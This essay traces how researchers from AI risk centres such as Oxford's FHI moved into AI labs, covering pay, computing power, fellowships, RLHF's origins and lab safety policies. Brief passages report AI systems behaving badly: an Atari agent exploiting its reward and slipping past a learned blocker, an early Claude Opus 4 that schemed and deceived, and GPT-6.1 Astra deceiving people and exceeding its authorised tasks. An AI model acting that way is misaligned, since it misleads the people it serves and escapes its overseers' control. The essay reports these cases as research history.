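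Tegmark's master's students worked on parts of this plan. Lad's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024) investigated a new way of producing programs automatically, and Liao's *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024) developed methods for interpreting networks too large for people to study by hand. Lad and Liao also co-wrote a paper that turned algorithms learned by small networks into ordinary code. Nobody has done this for a whole system like Gemini, and a company that needs to protect its users now has good reason to hire people for the easier task of monitoring. Tegmark could fairly reply that his complaint is that the labs are releasing systems they can monitor but can't prove safe.

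## Why researchers left the universities

People who moved from a centre to a lab have rarely published a full account of their reasons, so most of the evidence is indirect. Three causes are plausible: bad conditions at the university, better pay at the company, and access to the company's computing power and models. Each should produce a different pattern of moves. Bad conditions should push people towards every kind of employer, mostly after the conditions got worse. Pay should attract anyone a company will hire. Computing power should attract people who run experiments on large models, but not philosophers.

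### Conditions at Oxford

Working conditions at FHI are far better documented than those at the other centres. Sandberg writes that Oxford made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, so FHI used its short contracts to take chances on unusual people and let go of those who did not fit in. He thinks the contracts also put off careerists.

If a first contract lasted two and a half years and 30% of people stayed for a second one of the same length, in line with Sandberg's estimate, the average stay was 2.5 × 1.3 = 3.25 years. An institute of 40 people then had to hire about 12 a year to keep its size. The freeze on hiring and fundraising from 2020 stopped most replacements, but people kept leaving. By June 2022 FHI had only as many staff as in 2017, according to Ough, although the university had allowed a few hires after negotiation. Part of the fall came from the departure of GovAI, the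 largest team, in 2021.

Much of FHI's £13.3 million grant stayed unspent, so lack of money was not the problem. The administrators were overworked, and one of them jokingly defined "the Oxford" as a unit of work equal to the 308 emails behind one small grant. Tanya Singh, who ran operations, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

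FHI's last 15 months were worse. In January 2023 Bostrom published an offensive email about race and intelligence that he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, and apologised for it. He had learned that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Meanwhile his staff wanted to know whether the institute had a future, but the university would discuss that only with Bostrom, the suspended director. Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

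The faculty's side is harder to reconstruct because Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to speak to Ough, and the university only repeated its statement on the closure. But former staff concede some of the complaints. FHI's people travelled without filing risk assessments and used Gmail instead of university email. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. Each lapse was minor, but an employer is responsible for staff who travel on its business, and FHI had grown larger than the faculty that had to check its paperwork.

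The faculty and FHI also valued different work. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was widely cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI's was ideas that could improve the world. The faculty therefore had little reason to spend scarce administrative time on an institute that cared less and less about journal articles. FHI also annoyed the university by asking its biggest donor to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Sandberg admits that FHI made several serious missteps in communicating with the rest of Oxford, and thinks it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

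The freeze explains why FHI lost its staff, but not why some of them chose labs, since people who had to leave Oxford could also go to a think tank or another university. It also doesn't explain the best-known moves to labs, since Leike and Brundage left before the freeze and Dafoe left to take an offer from DeepMind.

A shortage of secure posts might affect computer science more widely. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) used online professional profiles to follow about 150,000 people who had published computer science papers. Three years after finishing their doctorates, 26% of the 2005 graduates were in tenure-track posts, the usual path to a permanent professorship, and 5% worked at one of six large technology firms. For 2020 graduates the figures were 15% and 11%. These figures alone don't show whether universities offered too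 few posts or graduates turned them down.

### Pay

The best figures on pay come from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They linked academic papers to US Census Bureau records of each author's jobs and earnings. Because matching by name alone would have produced many false matches, they searched for people with the right name who lived within 50 miles of the institution on the paper, then used job records to pick out the person who had worked there within two years of the paper's publication. This gave them earnings from 2001 to 2021 for 42,000 AI researchers, meaning people who published more in AI or a neighbouring field than in any other.

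In 2001 the top 1% of AI researchers earned about $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 at universities, in 2015 dollars. By 2021 they earned $1.94 million and $392,000, so the gap had grown from $294,000 to about $1.5 million. The true gap was probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised stock options. Among AI researchers overall, men earned an average of about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 at universities between 2011 and 2021, and women earned $113,000 and $77,000.

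Akcigit and colleagues measured the effect of a move by comparing people who left a university for industry with people who moved between universities. People who change jobs differ from people who stay, perhaps because they are more ambitious or less happy, and comparing two groups of job changers removes much of that difference. The researchers also held field, age and year constant. They studied moves made between 2004 and 2018 and followed each person from three years before the move to three years after.

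People who went to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison group would predict. They obtained about 6.3 times as many patents, but from a low base, because their chance of obtaining any patent in a year went up by only 6 percentage points. They earned 63% more, while scientists of all kinds who made the same move gained only 23%. The percentages for papers and earnings and the multiple for patents are converted from estimated differences in logarithms of −1.04 for papers, 1.84 for patents and 0.49 for earnings.

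Miserocchi and colleagues also found a fall in publishing, using different records and a different comparison group.

| After a move to industry | Akcigit and colleagues | Miserocchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Any employer outside universities | Six large technology firms |
| Compared with | People moving between universities | People starting tenure-track posts |
| Time after the move | 3 years | 5 years |
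| All papers per year | −65% | −57% |
| AI papers per year | Not separated | −46% |
| Patents per year | +530% | Not measured |
| Earnings | +63% | Not measured |

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year because researchers choose the six firms over universities. They warn that this figure is too high if researchers publish more than usual to attract an offer just before they move. They also found that people who joined the firms published less but became relatively more likely to write a highly cited AI paper. However, Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) found in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* that researchers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact after the move.

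The Census data cover only jobs in the United States, so they omit anyone who went from Oxford or Cambridge to DeepMind in London. They also end in the year Anthropic was founded, before ChatGPT made AI researchers much more sought after. Akcigit and colleagues report that after 2017 the share of under-40s who left universities each year for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who left for other firms stayed at 2.6%. A firm had to be at least 20 years old to count as established, which excluded OpenAI. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age only in 2018, which may account for part of the rise.

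Pay and departures rose together, but that does not show how many researchers would have stayed for a higher university salary. The firms that raised pay were also building much larger models in the same years, and the study cannot separate the appeal of higher pay from that of larger models.

For people from the centres, pay is probably a weaker explanation than it is for AI researchers in general. Despite its rich donors, FHI had to fit new staff into Oxford's pay scale, and Ough reports that some of its administrators could have earned vast corporate salaries. People who cared most about money would not have gone there. Still, someone with a year left on a contract and a family to support may see a 63% pay rise differently from a new graduate. Recent offers are also much larger. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High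 AI Pay Warps Science*). But he had co-founded a start-up, so his offer is a poor guide to what a lab would pay a postdoctoral researcher from Cambridge.

### Computing power and access to models

Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, gave the clearest statement of this motive from someone at a centre. When she joined DeepMind, she said she needed the data, computing power and budget that safety research on the most advanced models requires, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 爱范儿. Someone who moved mainly for the salary might give the same reason, but the shortage is real. The article reports that university labs built about 65% of large machine-learning models on their own in the early 2010s and fewer than 10% in the 2020s. By 2022, companies were building about 81% of the leading models without outside partners. Houssard calls the result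 a "compute divide" between universities and companies.

A university that bought enough chips could train a large model of its own, but it still could not examine the internals of Gemini or Claude without the owner's permission. A researcher who wants to know whether a company's next model will deceive its users has to work for the company or persuade it to cooperate. This is a stronger reason to join a lab than a shortage of chips, which a grant or a shared national computer could relieve.

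Access to computing power cannot be the whole explanation, because several people who moved did not need to train models. Dafoe, for example, worked on international politics and Shevlin on consciousness. Labs could offer them a say in decisions, or at least knowledge of what the companies were planning. An industry job may also give researchers more influence over legislators. Stephen Casper, the MIT alignment researcher who is now a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that a friend working on Capitol Hill said lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. This is one person's impression, reported second-hand.

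Recruits may expect too much from a company's data. Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economic research team and left the company in May 2026, told Tiku that records of how people use ChatGPT cannot show whether an outsourced worker is about to be replaced. A researcher would have to watch an employer redesign its work to learn that. An economist who joins a lab to study job losses may therefore gain less than an alignment researcher who joins to study its models.

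### The professors who left in 2026

By the summer of 2026 the labs were hiring people who already had secure university jobs. The Atlantic made a rough count and found more than 80 current and former professors at four leading AI companies, 爱范儿 reports. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University joked that "I'm joining Anthropic" had become a meme among academics.

*美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, 张's Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information, names four people who left in 2026. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California joined Google DeepMind in March. In July, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. Tiku's report in the Washington Post adds Tsimerman, who went to OpenAI, and three economists: Alexander Imas, who went to Google, and Chad Jones and Anton Korinek,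 who went to Anthropic. Six of the eight went to frontier labs, counting Imas's job at Google but not the two moves to Meta.

These people were not on short contracts or at a frozen institute. Tiku writes that a leading company offers them coveted data, immense computing resources, better pay, possibly stock options, and a chance to work on what the companies call the world's most urgent problem. 张 says computing power has been the main attraction since AI professors began leaving for Google and other firms about 15 years ago. Permanent posts would have helped FHI keep its junior staff, but the 2026 departures show that such posts are not enough to hold people whom several companies want.

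At least five of the eight are on leave, so they may return to their universities. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, says academics would ideally learn from industry and return to teach what they learned. But he expects most of his colleagues who went to labs on sabbatical to stay, because anyone used to a company's resources would find it very hard to go back to supervising students with little equipment. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the AI researchers who left universities were still in industry within five years, which partly supports his view. However, they counted everyone who left, and a professor with a post waiting is more likely to return than one who resigned.

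The labs also influence researchers who stay at universities. Casper said that most people on his old floor at MIT could picture themselves working for Anthropic one day, and that this can narrow the research they choose and the policies they recommend. In May 2026 he said he would never work for a large technology company. He would still accept money from a lab through a third party, partly because US government funding for science has become uncertain. He has a faculty post, although the other causes of departure affect him as much as anyone, so his case shows that a university can still keep an alignment researcher who has decided against the labs.

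### Would they have joined a lab anyway?

A centre changed someone's career only if that person would otherwise have done something else, and people with technical doctorates were likely to join a company anyway. About 41% of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2011 and about 71% in 2022, according to Stanford's *AI Index*, as cited by 爱范儿. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry. Many of the people at Oxford, Cambridge, MIT and Berkeley fit that description.

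The ideal test would give out posts at AI risk centres at random, but nobody has done this. Miserocchi and colleagues come closest, though they study conference papers rather than posts. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, publishes every submission with its reviewers' scores and the decision. Reviewers score papers from 1 to 10, and a 6 means a paper only just deserves acceptance. The conference accepts more than 80% of papers that average above 6.5 and rejects most of those below 5. For papers in between, much depends on the editor. When another leading conference had some of its papers reviewed twice in 2014, the second group of reviewers rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

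Miserocchi and colleagues took about 18,000 people who submitted to ICLR for the first time between 2017 and 2020, and asked how many later joined one of the six large firms. Accepted and rejected authors differ in many ways, so a simple comparison would mislead. They therefore estimated each author's probability of acceptance, *p*, from the scores, the author's age and education, and earlier papers and jobs. They then gave every rejected author a weight of

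*p* / (1 − *p*)

A rejected author who had an 80% chance of acceptance counts as four people, and one who had a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person. The preferred version uses weights that make the rejected group's averages match the accepted group's exactly on all these characteristics. The effect of acceptance is the change in the share of accepted authors working at the firms minus the change among the reweighted rejected authors. The analysis excludes anyone who already worked at one of the firms the year before.

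An accepted paper raised the chance of working at a large firm by about 3 percentage points one year after the conference, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two years. The study's abstract gives a range of 2 to 6 points. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, at up to 9.4 points after three years, and was about 2 points for established academics. Among students and postdocs, an accepted paper made men more likely to join a large firm and women more likely to get a tenure-track post.

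In the unweighted estimate, accepted authors were 54% more likely to join a firm than rejected ones. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the accepted authors who joined a firm would have done so without the paper, even though an ICLR paper is one of the best credentials a young AI researcher can have. The weighted estimates imply that the paper accounted for a larger share of the moves, but that many people would still have moved without it.

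The result has limits even for conference papers. After weighting, the rejected authors' average score was still 0.38 points lower than the accepted authors', so some of the effect may come from better work rather than acceptance itself. The six top firms are Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM, so a move to Google DeepMind counts as joining a top firm, but a move to OpenAI or Anthropic counts as joining an ordinary company. The job records stop in 2023.

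Neither economics study looks separately at people from AI risk centres. Unlike a paper, a centre can give a student a subject, a supervisor who knows people at the labs, and a reason to prefer safety work to product work. Its effect on a career could therefore have been much larger than a few percentage points in the early years. The effect was probably small for a machine-learning student at Berkeley in 2022, at least on whether she joined a company at all.

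Machine-learning graduates already had a common route into technology companies, but political scientists and philosophers did not. Without FHI, Dafoe would probably have remained a professor of international relations, and DeepMind might not have looked for someone like him. If the centres changed where anyone ended up working, they most likely did so in governance, though a handful of careers are too few to show how often. Frazier and his co-author Chandar turned away from the labs, as Casper did, so not everyone accepts an attractive offer. But researchers who explain in public why they stayed in academia are not a representative sample of those who stayed.

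### Training fellowships as another route

Since about 2021, training fellowships have offered a shorter way into the labs that does not require a university post. MATS alone now takes about 120 fellows at a time, three times FHI's staff at its peak, and has about 100 mentors.

*Where do AI safety fellows go?* is the largest collection of fellows' careers, with 647 profiles of alumni from nine programmes, found by hand. They include 218 from MATS, 118 from GovAI and 84 from ERA in Cambridge. About 80% of the alumni seemed to be still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. About a fifth had done a second fellowship. Among ERA's alumni, 20% went on to another programme, against 11% overall, so for some people ERA led to a more senior fellowship rather than directly to a job.

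The author estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, because they include only people who list their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field have less reason to list it, so 80% is probably too high. The author also used AI tools and personal judgement to decide quickly who counted as working in AI safety, and calls the result a rough indication. The published table does not show how many went to labs. The author has separately estimated that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. That estimate leaves out fellows on the safety teams, who matter most to the handover account.

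MATS's own survey gives a much higher figure, which is hard to believe. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni responded, and MATS analysed 106 of them by intake. Its table links between 50% and 100% of each intake to a frontier lab, or about 86 of the 106 (81%) overall. The same table puts 83% to 100% of each intake at AI safety organisations. Both could be true only if the categories overlap heavily, and MATS does not define them. The lab column may include looser links than employment. MATS warns that respondents were the more engaged and successful alumni, and treats the survey as an upper bound on the programme's effect.

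The alumni's views of what helped them are more informative. Respondents could name more than one benefit, and 32 named better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. CVs, connections and references together received 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skills. These answers fit the ICLR study, in which a visible mark of quality affected people's careers even when their work was about equally good. If fellowships work largely by providing such marks, they help labs find people who were already able, and a centre's name on a CV may have done the same.

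MATS could test this better than any centre could, because it scores its applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme. For the main research track, it combined scores for research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). The 600 or so people with the highest totals went on to the final stage, where mentors chose the fellows. Applicants just above and just below that line must have been almost equally good. By tracking both groups for a few years, MATS could measure how much a chance at a place changes someone's career. Some of those who just missed out would find another fellowship or a doctorate, so the test would compare MATS with the next best option, which is what matters to a funder.

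## What the researchers did inside the labs

The fullest evidence of what people from the centres did inside the companies is about training AI systems from human judgements and deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. Former FHI staff took part in both.

### Learning from human intervention

A program that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Saunders and Sastry helped run an Atari experiment at Oxford that was meant to prevent this. A person blocked harmful moves, and a second program, the Blocker, learned to copy the person's decisions. Whenever either one blocked a move, the game received a safe move instead, and the program playing the game lost points for the attempt.

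Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, also tested the penalty on its own. In Pong, they counted moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. A program that lost points for going there, but was not blocked, never completely stopped going there, because as it kept learning it forgot how bad the zone was and had to go back to relearn this.

Road Runner, in which a bird flees a coyote, was harder. Programs that play it tend to learn to die at the right moment so that they can repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program learned another. It went to the top right corner of the screen and waited for the coyote, and the Blocker, which had presumably seen nothing similar in training, did not intervene. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes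 in the Blocker's examples, and the death rate fell to a twentieth of what it had been.

They also worked out how long a person would have to watch:

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

Here *t* is the time a person needs for one observation, *N* is the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, and *ρ* is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong the values were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, so the person needed a little over four hours. But *ρ* rises as the learner gets safer. A learner that already avoided the zone would attempt a catastrophe about once in 100,000 observations, and the person would have to watch for 110 days without a break. The researchers therefore said their version would not scale.

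Robotics researchers took up the idea. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) built on the Atari experiment, and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites it along with an earlier FHI paper. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to correct a robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person stands by in case both agents fail. Its designers trace the approach mainly to other work on teaching robots by correction, with FHI as one source among several. FHI's papers were enough to spread the idea without anyone changing employer.

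### Learning from human preferences

The method behind today's chat models came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), published a month before the paper by Saunders and his colleagues. Leike was at DeepMind, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei were at OpenAI.

This is the method that taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The program that learns to predict which of two clips a person will prefer is called the reward model. It gives every moment of behaviour a score and adds up the scores in each clip. If the totals are *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability

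exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

When the reward model gives two options equal totals, it predicts that each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting who will win. The researchers adjusted the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made, and trained the robot or game player to earn the highest score from it.

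People judged less than 1% of what the program did. The researchers estimated that an Atari game took about $25 of computing and $36 of human judgement, for five hours of judging, so human supervision no longer cost far more than the machine's time. But people have to keep judging during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

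The two schemes solve different problems. Saunders and his colleagues wanted to prevent the terrible mistakes a program can make while it learns from preferences. A company training a chatbot can tolerate such mistakes because nobody outside the company sees the model's bad answers before its release.

FHI contributed little directly to the 2017 preferences paper. Christiano and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as one source of concern about misaligned goals, and thank Owain Evans and eight other people for reading drafts. They also cite a 2016 paper that Leike wrote with Evans, David Krueger and John Salvatier, about a program that must give something up to see its reward. That work might have suggested a better way to choose which clips to show people, but they left this for later. They say their algorithm follows work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and their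 way of asking people follows a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and colleagues. Neither group belonged to an AI risk centre. The paper also has a link to Berkeley, since the researchers describe their method as a possible special case of a framework that Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan had published the year before.

Sandberg does not credit FHI with the method. His list of the institute's safety research includes human intervention and inferring people's values from their behaviour, but not preference comparisons. Ough writes that Leike helped create the method "after a period at FHI". The order is correct, but the wording could suggest a stronger connection between FHI and the method than the papers support.

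The project would probably have gone ahead without Leike. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalls that he first wrote about the idea in 2015 and took it up when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated judgements, but Amodei persuaded him to use real people's. Christiano was a research associate of FHI by 2021, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. This was a looser tie than a staff post, and his ideas on the subject came from elsewhere.

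### From simulated robots to chat models

Leike set out a broader plan at DeepMind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). He and his colleagues proposed learning what users want and then training a system to do it, with AI assistants helping people to judge work too complicated for them to check alone. They cited research by Evans's group on inferring preferences from people who are ignorant or inconsistent. Christiano's team at OpenAI was meanwhile applying human feedback to language models. Leike took over when Christiano left at the start of 2021.

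*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Leike was one of the two team leaders. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers to other requests. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which they then used to train InstructGPT.

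The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where it should have used only the supplied text, but it was no less biased. The researchers warned that they had matched the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, not to human values in general.

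One of their tests was TruthfulQA, which Evans had helped to create at FHI. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to its questions about twice as often as GPT-3 did. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in nearly the same way as InstructGPT. TruthfulQA was a more direct FHI contribution to chat models than anything in the 2017 papers, and Evans worked on it without joining a company.

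### Did the method speed up commercial AI?

Critics inside the alignment field say training on human feedback did more harm than good because it turned an awkward text predictor into a product that millions of people wanted. In their view, alignment researchers helped start the commercial race they feared.

Christiano defends the work by arguing that researchers can't study the harder ways human supervision fails until they have built the simple version, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. He also thinks the method mattered little commercially, since training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would soon have adopted it anyway. He guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

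A critic replied under Christiano's post that ChatGPT's success was mostly due to human feedback and had led to about $10 billion in extra investment in AI. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that range and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the effect could be several times larger, because the extra money went to companies trying to build general AI.

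The InstructGPT results count somewhat against Christiano on imitation. Contractors preferred the full model to one that had only imitated their examples 73% of the time. But the researchers had trained the full model to satisfy these contractors' preferences, and a better score with them does not translate neatly into revenue. In any case, if Leike's year in Oxford did little to produce the method, it also did little to produce the race, so FHI deserves as little blame as credit.

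### Rules for dangerous models

FHI's connection to the labs is more direct in governance. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, both by then at DeepMind, published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with colleagues who included Jade Leung of OpenAI and Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung of GovAI. All five had worked in FHI's governance programme. The paper proposes that before developers continue training a model or release it, they test whether it can do something very dangerous, such as carry out a major cyberattack, and whether it tends to use such abilities against people's wishes. Developers need both tests because a capable model may never try to do harm, and a badly behaved one may be too weak to succeed.

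Google DeepMind adopted a similar rule, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. Dafoe announced it with Anca Dragan, who had come from CHAI's faculty, and their colleague Helen King. The framework defines "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. The company aimed to test its models whenever the effective computing power behind them had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further fine-tuning, to get warning before a model reached a critical level. It would then have to tighten security, restrict the model's release, or both.

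Google DeepMind's framework is the best example of people from the centres writing a lab's rules. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published similar policies in 2023, and governments were about to ask companies for them at a summit in Seoul, so Google DeepMind would probably have needed a framework even without Dafoe or Dragan. They are more likely to have influenced its contents.

No frontier lab is known to have adopted the windfall clause, although Cullen O'Keefe, who led the proposal at FHI, went to work at OpenAI. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019, before he and his colleagues published the idea, and it removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025.

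The companies can also rewrite their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes this as removing a core safety commitment. Google DeepMind instead extended its written framework in 2025 to cover manipulation and models that might resist control. But that year 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing the model's safety tests. Google said it had kept its commitments.

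FHI's researchers had foreseen this pressure. Sandberg describes *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman that models AI projects that can go faster by taking less care. If the winner takes everything, each project has a reason to skimp on safety. In the model, the danger increases when there are more competitors and when they can see how far ahead the others are. OpenAI's clause about competitors allows one careless company to lower the standard at another. The governance staff who came from FHI surely knew this argument, but they lacked the authority to prevent the lower safety standards it predicted.

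A company might answer that a pledge to stop while competitors continue was never realistic, and that a weaker rule it will follow is worth more. That could be true of Anthropic's change, but the model also predicts that a company in a race would reach this conclusion.

### Resignations

Leike publicly explained why he left OpenAI. He had co-led its superalignment team, which was working on how to control systems more capable than people. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes his statement that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products". Access to computing power was one of the main reasons for alignment researchers to leave universities, and OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough.

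OpenAI dissolved the team after Leike left. By August 2024 only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term dangers of AI remained, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April. Kokotajlo openly criticised the company and his figures are rough, but Goldman names ten people who had left, including Jeff Wu and John Schulman, who had worked on InstructGPT with Leike. Some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could do similar research. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

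Saunders had left OpenAI that February. In August he and Kokotajlo wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have regulated the most powerful models, to say that OpenAI's objections did "not seem in good faith". Saunders testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September, and the governor of California vetoed the bill at the end of that month. His experience inside OpenAI gave him authority with legislators, but he still lost to lobbying by OpenAI and other firms.

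Kokotajlo does not regret joining OpenAI. He told Goldman that he had learned useful things and probably made a positive difference, though he wished he had left sooner. He also said that people inside a company take their sense of what is reasonable from the majority and from their own incentives. That would weaken the case for sending careful people to labs, because some would gradually adopt the views they had gone there to challenge.

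The most widely noticed resignation was that of Jacob Coxon in September 2026, who had no known tie to any of the centres. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he had a financial reason to stay quiet a little longer. His post received more than 115 million views.

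Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An employee who can say this in public has more freedom than critics of the labs often assume, but it is alarming to hear it from the person in charge of the work. Within days the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, think their statements added to the attention Coxon had attracted. Coxon seems to have done more for public debate in a week than most safety researchers do in years.

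### What the labs let staff publish

Researchers publish far fewer papers after moving to industry, but paper counts don't show whether the company stopped them or they had other work. Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and said the communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate. His account agrees with that of the anonymous former employee who described the company's review process to Transformer, although the two may have shared the same complaints while working there.

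Miles Brundage made a milder complaint when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote that the company now attracted so much attention, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He also wanted to be less biased. He had led OpenAI's policy research, so the limits on publishing affected senior staff too.

Until May 2024, former employees could also lose shares they had already earned if they criticised OpenAI, under the terms of its departure agreements. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them. In June, Kokotajlo and Saunders signed an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

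The pressure extends beyond OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay protects the company's products more than it hides dangers, but it still matters to anyone who joined hoping to share safety research quickly, because a competitor may release two new models before a paper comes out.

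### Work after the labs

Leung took the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities into government. She is chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, which worked with its American counterpart in 2024 to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. The companies agreed to these tests voluntarily, so the institute's influence depended on their cooperation, as a lab employee's would.

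Brundage founded a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote independent audits of AI companies. He had made a similar case in a 2020 report with Avin and Belfield, and worked at OpenAI for four more years before leaving to pursue it. He may have changed some decisions there that nobody has made public, but he evidently concluded that a company employee was the wrong person to build a system for checking companies.

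Charlotte Stix moved from OpenAI to Apollo Research, which has affected at least one release. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, because that version schemed and deceived more than earlier models. Anthropic corrected the problem before releasing the final version. Stix works on governance and may not have taken part in the tests. The episode suggests that testers can sometimes influence a company from outside, provided it gives them the model in time.

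O'Keefe has returned to legal research at a non-profit, and no public dispute explains his departure. There is too little evidence to judge what he or Shevlane achieved inside the labs. This is probably typical. The public record makes safety staff look less influential than they are, because people who resign in protest describe the arguments they lost, while people who won an argument seldom publish the details.

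### OpenAI's shelved model and METR's review

Safety staff delayed a product in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company had just released GPT-6 Astra, which Hiscott and Hendrycks report was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

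Delaying a model costs a company money, so the delay is much stronger evidence of influence than a published framework. The AI risk centres deserve little credit for it, however, because Jain came from Madry's group at MIT, which was not one of them. The 2023 proposal by Shevlane, Dafoe and Leung may have influenced the tests, but OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid selling an agent that exceeds its instructions. The delay was also fairly short, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

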